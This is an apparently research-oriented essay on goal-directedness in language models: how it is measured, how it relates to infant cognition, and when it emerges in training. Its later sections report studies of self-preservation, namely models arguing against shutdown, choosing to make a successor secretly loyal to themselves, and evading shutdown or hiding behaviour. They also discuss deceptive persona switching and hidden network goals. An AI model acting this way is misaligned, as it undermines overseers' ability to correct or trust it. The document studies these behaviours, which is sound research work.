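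Even the larger model's score is less impressive than it looks, because the 11 questions in each task are variations on one question, so the 44 questions aren't independent tests. Its results on causal reasoning were also erratic. It got every question about simple physical causes and effects right, but only 18% of those about working out a causal structure, where the smaller model got 82%. Dhole suggests that the scores may depend strongly on how a task is framed. Still, training on as many words as a child encounters might be enough to teach a model something about beliefs.

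There is better evidence that language helps children learn about beliefs. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth pass false-belief tasks at about the same age as hearing children. Most deaf children, however, have hearing parents and often learn their first full language late. Brenda Schick and colleagues reported in 2007 that these children were delayed even on versions of the task that required very little language. They can watch other people, live in families and have goals of their own, so ordinary social experience does not seem to be enough for them to learn about beliefs at the usual age.

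A similar delay can last into adulthood. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua came together in new schools and began to create a sign language. The first group's version had few signs for thinking and knowing, and younger children later enriched it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found in 2009 that adults from the first group did worse on a picture-based false-belief task than teenagers who had learned the richer version. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

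The Nicaraguan groups were small, and better language also brings better conversations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the conversations. But the finding fits the text-prediction position well, because a phrase like "she thinks it's in the cupboard" puts a belief next to the fact it contradicts more plainly than any movement does. The finding is weaker support for the idea that text alone would be enough, because the signers had spent decades among people before they learned the signs.

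### What someone wants and what someone sees

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 models on questions about what people in pictures of everyday scenes intended, and about how a group of cans in a picture would look to a doll facing them from another side, as in Piaget's three mountains test. All the models scored above chance on intentions, and GPT-4o was close to human accuracy. None scored above chance on the doll's view. Larger models did better on intentions but not on the doll's view.

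Gao and colleagues argue that the models are egocentric, like young children who describe the scene as they see it themselves. The models mostly scored below chance, which egocentrism explains better than random confusion does. But difficulty with mental rotation could explain at least part of the result more simply. To know what the doll sees, you have to rotate the scene in your mind, and in Tan and Cardinal's 2026 comparison with children, every model, including GPT 5.3, was close to chance at rotating plain shapes, a task that doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenes of people are more like the pictures in training data than the cans are.

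The contrast makes sense if models learn about people largely through words. Captions and stories often explain why someone is running for a bus, but rarely describe how the bus looks from across the road.

### From movement to description

A written list of an agent's actions falls between a story that states a goal and a video that only shows movement. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with toy blocks. An agent picks up block A, stacks it on S, and then stacks C on A. The model correctly chooses the goal in which C is on A and A is on S. The list doesn't state the goal, so the model has to infer it, but whoever wrote the list has already divided the movement into meaningful steps and named the blocks. Someone watching the trapezoid animations has to divide the movement and identify the objects as well as infer the goal.

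It is not yet clear which part of that work causes most of the errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models to questions about images and videos. It attributes 94% of them to misreading what a scene showed or missing what it implied, and only a few to bad reasoning from the right facts. However, another language model did the sorting, and missing what a scene implies could include missing someone's goal, so the errors weren't all failures to see what was shown. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) suggests that many were not. There, six of seven models correctly identified the relevant detail in at least 70% of cases, but were far less accurate on the questions that depended on it.

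Results from a program that combines the two approaches answer the question more directly. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn the rules of a situation, such as a door needing two keys, into a model of the agent and its surroundings. The language model also identified what was in each square of the grid, and an inverse planning program then worked out the agent's goals. The combination matched human judgements better than much larger models did, including OpenAI's o3.

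When the researchers kept the written model but had the language model make the final inference itself, the match was significantly worse. They also had Gemini or GPT-4o describe the videos for another program to reason about, but the descriptions were often wrong or incomplete. These models therefore had difficulty both reading the movement and inferring a goal from it, though newer ones may do better at either. Inverse planning still works well when designers supply the structure. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), from November, reports a correlation of 0.88 between such a program's inferences and people's.

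Language models therefore have strong expectations about what people in described situations want and believe, and text can account for much of this. They are less reliable at inferring goals from raw movement, and the models that do it well have learned from images or had help from their designers. Infants, by contrast, seem to understand that a reach is aimed at a toy long before they can understand a sentence about wanting one.

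## How goal-directedness is measured in language models

Suppose a model checks 200 invoices and misses the errors in ten of them. If it also misses those errors when given the ten invoices one at a time, it probably did its best. If it catches them all that way, it could have done better on the full batch. The score is 190 out of 200 in both cases, so task success alone can't separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between capabilities, or what a system can do, and propensities, or what it tends to do. Goal-directedness is a propensity, but researchers can only measure it with tasks that also require capabilities.

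### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A model that acts at random gets 0, and a model that does everything it can gets 1, even if it can't do much.

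To estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities, they chose tasks that break into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model has a few blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, a 7 cm block will look taller than an 8 cm block about 17% of the time. Averaging four readings of each block reduces this to about 3%.

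Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated towers show what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully when building a tower as it did when measuring a single block.

With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the best two is 17 cm tall. The other numbers in this example are invented.

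| Average tower height | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Full use of its measuring ability | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm |
| What it actually builds | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 | 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 |

The two models perform equally well, but A measures better than B when measuring is the only task, and A doesn't fully use that ability when it builds.

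Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 were like A in at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without them. The length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation.

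The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which also included dividing blocks into two equal towers and building them despite distractions. The ranking was similar when they were compared on how persistently they rebuilt a collapsed tower. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least on tasks with blocks. The score also differs from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on that task, but about as many as their abilities predicted.

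Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below its ability. One possible reason is that developers also train models to be brief. A model that stops measuring early may be serving that goal, while the score covers only the goal in the prompt.

### Preferences that don't motivate

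A model with goals of its own should presumably work harder when its work serves them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted about 94% of new ones. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

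Language models acting as blind judges preferred the entry written for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, they preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. The models wrote worse entries when the money would go to something harmful, so they weren't just ignoring the sponsor. A model can therefore have stable preferences when it chooses between outcomes without those preferences acting as goals when it works.

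### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Researchers can also test for goal-directedness by checking how a system responds to change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse fits this definition because it will change direction if it learns that the cheese has moved, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

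A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together are one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its weights no longer change. Language models blur this distinction because they can adjust without retraining, for example when a prompt says that someone has swapped the left and right buttons.

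MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea of explaining behaviour by a goal into a number, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision,

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(a | s) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

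where P_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × U(s, a)). Here s is the situation, a is the action, and U(s, a) is how well the action is expected to serve the supposed goal. As in the program that solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, β stands for how reliably the system picks the better action. The researcher uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed. With several decisions, the differences add up.

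In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best β gives this move the same probability, 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because its moves can be predicted just as well from where the cheese is.

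Unlike the measure based on subtasks, MEG doesn't automatically allow for ability. A mouse with a blocked nose that finds the cheese 60% of the time would score 0.02, however hard it tried, unless the researcher's model of the situation included the blocked nose. The score also depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. A system that always responds the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text wouldn't be very informative. A researcher would have to pick an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program runs.

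Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. For example, a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

Woodward solved this problem for two particular goals by swapping the toys. Researchers can separate any two goals they have thought of if they can find a situation where the goals would lead to different actions. They can't rule out goals that nobody has thought of, so every score is relative to a list of candidates. That makes the measures less objective, but still useful for comparing models on the same list. Behaviour can also reveal only a limited amount about what an agent will do in new situations, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and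 Everitt, 2025) derives such limits mathematically for agents guided by a world model.

### Watching a model find its way

Examining a model's internals may help measure its goal-directedness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time.

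The model did worse in harder mazes, as a limited but goal-directed agent would. It chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

Keys distracted the model more. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data that keys help players progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

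They also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The map was imprecise, but even on the largest grids it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these steps would be right on an imprecise map by chance, but the result suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the maze.

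A probe of the model's internal activity identified its next step 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. The map became less accurate, with the share of correct squares falling from 75% to 60%, and sequences of five or more steps became harder to recover. The model seems to start with a rough overall plan and then concentrate on its next move. But the researchers couldn't reliably change its moves by editing this activity, so the probes may be detecting information that the model doesn't use to choose a move.

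### Knowing and not doing

A model may also know what it should do and not do it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in the same model with a similar maze. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

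with both values based on the model's own estimated beliefs. Suppose the model is 70% sure that going up leads to a square worth 1, and 30% sure that it leads into a wall, worth 0. Going up is then worth 0.7. If going left is worth 0.4 and the model goes left, the gap is 0.3. If it goes up and hits the wall, the gap is zero, because it made a reasonable choice given what it believed.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes became worse at locating the model. So reasoning seems to improve how the model uses the information it has more than how well it tracks its own location. In three cases, the model moved into a wall after correctly reporting that the wall blocked its way.

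The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates of what the model valued were poor. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions in new positions before it reasoned and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the apparent gap could therefore come from errors in these estimates.

The model usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, and its reports about the maze rarely changed when its preferred move did. When Okcu and colleagues gave it reasoning from a different position, it mostly favoured the move that fit that reasoning over the one that fit the maze in the prompt.

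Other tasks show similar gaps. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model identified the right option in its reasoning 89% of the time in a problem like choosing between slot machines, but often failed to choose it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a smaller gap in newer models. The gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two possible actions, but returned in games with three.

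### Keeping a goal and choosing one

A goal-directed system should also stick to its goal under pressure to pursue a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as maximising profit, and sent them news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted from their goal to some extent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026 update), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in newer models under the same pressure.

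But when the newer models took over from an older one that had already drifted from its goal, several of them also drifted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. This weakness fits the text-prediction account, because after a long record of someone neglecting a goal, the most likely continuation is more neglect.

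In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In a potion-making game, 175 people and five models picked one of six potions on each of 144 turns and tried to work out its recipe. Nobody told them to learn all six recipes, but a surprise test at the end covered every potion.

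People tried a range of potions, gradually learned the recipes, and differed a lot from one another. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly chose easy potions and kept making ones they had already solved. They succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also preferred easy potions, but did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people's choices and learned nearly every recipe, though its choices were less varied than theirs. Asking the models to reason, asking them to imitate the human participants, or replacing the potions with invented words made little difference to this pattern.

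Repeating an easy potion isn't necessarily a failure, because the game had no stated goal. GPT-5 may have treated each success as the goal, whereas people seemed to want to learn the recipes. But the result shows that a model can be good at reaching goals and still choose quite different goals from a person's when none are assigned.

### What infant methods would add

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, recommend two practices from developmental psychology: using unfamiliar materials, so that the answer can't come from past experience, and adding control conditions that rule out simple associations. Researchers could apply both in the maze experiments.

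Arghal and colleagues compared mazes that had a useless key with mazes that had no extra object, so the model might have been drawn to any object. A maze with the key beside one route and an equally familiar object, such as a spoon, beside the other would show whether keys are special. Woodward's test included both toys from the start for the same reason.

Researchers could also keep the goal fixed and change how the model can reach it. They could show a model a record of its own earlier trips around a wall and then open a gap in the wall. A model pursuing the goal should go through the gap, while one that continues the pattern in the text would go around again. Rotating the maze doesn't test this, because it gives the model no old route to repeat.

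Experiments on animals do the reverse by changing the value of the goal while keeping the means the same. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenters then make the reward worthless to it. After moderate training the rat presses less, which suggests that it was pressing for the reward. After extensive training it keeps pressing out of habit. A researcher could similarly tell a model halfway through a task that the result no longer matters.

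Finally, the tests need controls for surface cues, like the rod that replaced the hand in Woodward's experiment. A model might move toward a square because the prompt calls it the "goal", a word that often goes with success in text. Researchers could give that square an invented name and put the word "goal" on a square that does nothing. An open model gives a probability for every possible move, so they wouldn't need to infer surprise from looking times. They could run the same tests on checkpoints from different stages of training, although they would need to write each test as a record for a base model to continue.

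## At which stage of training goal-directed behaviour appears

Most developers release only the finished model, so researchers who want to know when a tendency appeared have to train small models of their own or use an open model family such as Olmo 3. They have done both, but instead of mazes or towers they have mostly used quicker tests, in which the model reads about a situation and states what it would do.

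### What models learn from reading about AI

If AI systems in the training text usually behave badly, a model might learn to expect bad behaviour from an AI, including itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. For one model, they filtered out documents about AI and about sinister machines like HAL 9000, around 9% of the total. They trained others on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chooses well in one set of these documents and badly in the other.

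Each test question told the model that it was an AI and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always gives the model something useful for many different goals, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after the same SFT and DPO.

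| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added in roughly the last tenth | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI added in roughly the last tenth | 6.0% | 24.2% |
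| Well-behaved AI added in the last billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary base model's 44.7% and the 50.8% in the third row are therefore close to no preference. The results don't show that ordinary web text makes a model want power. The 0.9% and the 73.5% are real tendencies, which the models learned from text alone.

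The effect carried over to 1,503 questions that no synthetic document had covered. On these, including documents about well-behaved AI throughout training cut misaligned choices from 39.6% to 5.9%. The effect may not extend much further, because the documents dealt with the same kinds of danger as these questions, and stories that gave *Huckleberry Finn* a kindly AI companion worked much less well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also reports that documents are especially effective at setting values, although it could not compare them cleanly with full instruction tuning.

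Text at the end of training influenced base models most. Half a billion synthetic tokens added at the end had more effect than ten times as many spread throughout training. After post-training, late text no longer had an advantage, but the models trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option less often than the others.

The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model, and it is hard to explain why. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that already represents it clearly. But this model improved sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad examples in its data was still the same, and they found no obvious error in their set-up to explain this. They trained each model only once, so chance may have played a part.

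These experiments support the text-prediction position on one point, which is that text can set a tendency before the model receives any reward. They do not establish whether the tendency is goal-directed, because the model answers with a single letter and nothing happens afterwards that it could adjust to. Tice and colleagues also did not apply reinforcement learning. Their documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, much as Jose and Stastny's documents did not protect a model rewarded for cheating.

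### Learning to argue for one's own survival

Supervised fine-tuning can add a tendency that lasts beyond a single answer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one training example, the question is "Are you alive?" and the reply is that the model is not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work.

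The researchers then had another model talk to the trained ones for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios. In one conversation, the trained model was running a university help desk during an account migration and argued for keeping itself in service. A judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation but noted that the model neither refused instructions nor deceived anybody. So a model trained only to imitate short answers can keep arguing for the same outcome throughout a conversation, though this falls well short of acting to bring it about.

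### Olmo 3, checkpoint by checkpoint

Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to survive, gather resources and avoid interference, an idea called the instrumental convergence thesis. If it applies to language models, reinforcement learning might bring out such behaviour, since it rewards success directly.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on 16 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 Think model. The model responded to the same 76 scenarios at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed reasoning of this kind, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. In one scenario, the model manages a five-day project and has to write the daily report. A team member falls ill on the first day, and the boss may replace the model if the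 project looks likely to fail.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. The evidence for the rise during early reinforcement learning is weak. The peak, at step 200, is only six scenarios above the DPO result, and the checkpoints on either side of it scored 34.2% and 38.2%. It is also the highest of 15 later checkpoints, and the highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value. A simpler reading is that the rate rose during DPO, stayed about level for several hundred steps, and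 then fell.

Even the rise during DPO could be due to chance. Eighteen scenarios changed to instrumental and eight changed the other way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. The fall from SFT to the end of training is better supported. Thirteen scenarios changed away from instrumental and three changed to it, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The larger Olmo 3 model also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end, though nobody has tested its intermediate checkpoints.

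The judging is a more serious worry, because the second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have flagged nothing at all. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, 55% at step 200 and 88% at the end. After SFT, GPT-4o flagged 25.0% of responses and the judges agreed on 75.0%. At the end, it flagged 11.8% and they agreed on 88.2%. In both cases, the judges agreed on exactly the share of responses that GPT-4o did not flag, as they would if Gemini had flagged none. The published score differences are consistent with this, since they equal GPT-4o's own average score at both checkpoints. If so, agreement rose only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the second judge does not support either the rise or the fall in flagged responses.

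The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length can reach that limit before it makes a decision. If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, part of the fall could come from responses that ended before the model decided.

If the fall is real, Alparslan and colleagues have a sensible explanation for it. An automatic check on a maths answer gives a model no reason to gather resources or deceive anyone, so training on such checks may make other habits less likely. But the model may not have become less goal-directed, because many of the scenarios supply a goal, and a model that pursued it vigorously by honest means would score zero. The test also records only what the model wrote about its plans, because it couldn't carry them out. Because the measurements begin after SFT, they can't show how much of the initial 25% was already in the base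 model.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning only elicits abilities, by making a model use more reliably what it could already do. Others think it creates new ones. They usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

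pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. That is a large improvement on a single attempt. But given 64 attempts, the original model already had a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once, so training could add little. If training had created the ability, the original model should have kept failing however often it tried.

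Results on mathematics have mostly favoured elicitation. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that base models often match, and sometimes overtake, their trained versions when both get enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The model had concentrated on the solutions that usually worked and lost some of the rare ones.

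The order of training may be partly responsible. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining. The model's success rate on school maths problems improved both with one attempt per problem and with 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning improved the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 32.

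The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is stronger when models use tools, but not as strong as it looks. A search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than with 16 before it. But training could produce about the same result by raising the chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 15%, since 16 attempts at 2% and two at 15% both give a 28% chance of at least one success. Sixteen attempts are therefore too few to show that a model can't do something.

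Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions. Each question required two searches, the second depending on the first, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person came from. The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once. It solved 81 after reinforcement learning on 200 training problems, and 73 after imitating expert solutions to the same problems.

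The gain of four questions could be due to chance. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before, but on maths problems unrelated to the training it also gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because nine questions were solved only by the model trained with rewards and one only by the model trained by imitation. Imitation had made the model's searches much more uniform, with about 15 different sequences of queries per question instead of 40. Zhai and colleagues think the rewards worked by favouring strategies the model already had. The model they began with had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from their results what rewards would add to a base model.

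*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds some evidence from inside networks. It finds 13 features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. Most of the features that mattered were there from the beginning.

The two 2025 studies that Marks and colleagues cite also conflict. Guo and colleagues' encryption result suggests that later training elicits abilities the model already has, while Donoway and colleagues' chess result suggests that it creates new ones. But Marks and colleagues describe the chess result as coming from fine-tuning, so it shows that later training can create abilities without showing that rewards in particular do.

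Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand. Rewards make full solutions more common if the model sometimes produces them, but there is no full solution to reinforce if the model can carry out every step and never combines them. Qu found both cases in small models with made-up tasks. Some models that had mastered every step failed to improve through reinforcement learning alone, but a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough to make it effective. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly argues that problems a model never solves need some outside structure before rewards can help. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes new abilities to whatever brings them within the model's reach, such as search, interaction or new information,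 rather than to reinforcement learning as such.

### A rare habit and a reliable one

This dispute is about abilities, but goal-directedness is a tendency. Suppose a base model tries another approach after 2% of failed tests, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. On the elicitation view, nothing new has appeared, because the base model could already try another approach. But a system that gives up 98% of the time is not pursuing the goal of passing the test, and one that tries again 90% of the time is at least much closer to doing so. Reinforcement learning could therefore create goal-directedness without creating any new abilities.

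The habits that reinforcement learning builds on seem to come from text. In a 2025 study that Qu describes, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues identified four that help models improve under reinforcement learning: checking one's work, backing up after a mistake, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less from the same training, but further pretraining on text rich in such reasoning largely made up the difference. All four are part of pursuing a goal, and people write them down when they explain how they solved a problem.

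Developers now add this kind of material on purpose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining meant to prepare a model for work as an agent. The prepared model stayed about two percentage points ahead at repairing real software through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That is too few steps to show whether it would learn more from rewards over longer training.

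Goal-directed behaviour can develop without training on text: reinforcement learning has produced game-playing networks that started from random weights and learned to pursue a goal and adjust to their opponents. But games are unusually easy to start learning this way. In Go, one side wins even if both move at random, so the network gets informative rewards from the start. A network with random weights that had to write a working program would produce gibberish and fail every time, so it would learn nothing. For most tasks language models do, pretraining makes the first successes possible.

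### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues accept that post-training might give a network some agency of its own, and they describe a range of views on how much agency the network has.

On the most alarming view, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and could stop playing it. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine, much as in janus's account of simulators, and any goals belong to the Assistant.

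The router view falls between these. On this view, post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to play, and the choices serve a goal that none of the personas has. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep users engaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can play a patient tutor or a joker. Half the users like the tutor and half like the joker, and users send an average of ten messages to a persona they like and two to one they don't. A model that always plays the tutor gets six messages per user on average. If it learns to switch personas whenever a user sounds bored, and switches before the user leaves, it gets about ten.

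The tutor persona wants to teach and the joker persona wants to amuse. Neither is trying to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole prolongs it, and would adjust if users' tastes changed. Examining each persona's motives would reveal nothing wrong. However, the router that chooses between them would be fairly crude. It might fail in situations unlike its training, and developers could probably guess its goal from what they had rewarded.

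A router can also make a model deceptive without any persona lying. In another of Marks and colleagues' examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Asking about a 2023 film in the same message could show which it learned, because only Alice could answer that part.

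The evidence rules out only the extremes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base version was usually close to even. A pure predictor of text should have stayed close to even after further training, because the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. The preference might belong to the network itself, or the Assistant's character might have carried over into the other roles the network plays.

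Outside conversations, however, finished models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a file and continued with the file's technical details. This suggests that it was not acting on plans of its own.

The engagement example suggests a better test, because the three views put the drive to prolong conversations in different places.

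| View | Where the drive would show | When it would disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral engine | In the Assistant's own choices | When the model plays somebody else |
| Router | In the timing of switches between personas | When the prompt holds the model to one persona |
| Masked alien | In every persona, perhaps even outside chats | Only when hiding it was useful |

Researchers could train such a model, have it play a strict tutor throughout, and check whether the lessons still drag on. If the lessons do, the router explanation is wrong. Leakage from the Assistant could still explain the result, so the researchers would also have to look for behaviour that fits the engagement goal but not the Assistant's character. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

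More reinforcement learning could change the stage at which goal-directed behaviour appears. *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that choosing a good persona may not control certain tendencies if strong enough training always produces them because they are useful for almost any goal.

### What each stage can take credit for

Pretraining is the most likely source of the components of goal-directed behaviour and of a model's first expectations about what an AI would do. The evidence that pretraining alone makes a model pursue an outcome is weak, because Tice and colleagues measured choices between two letters and Alparslan and colleagues didn't test a base model.

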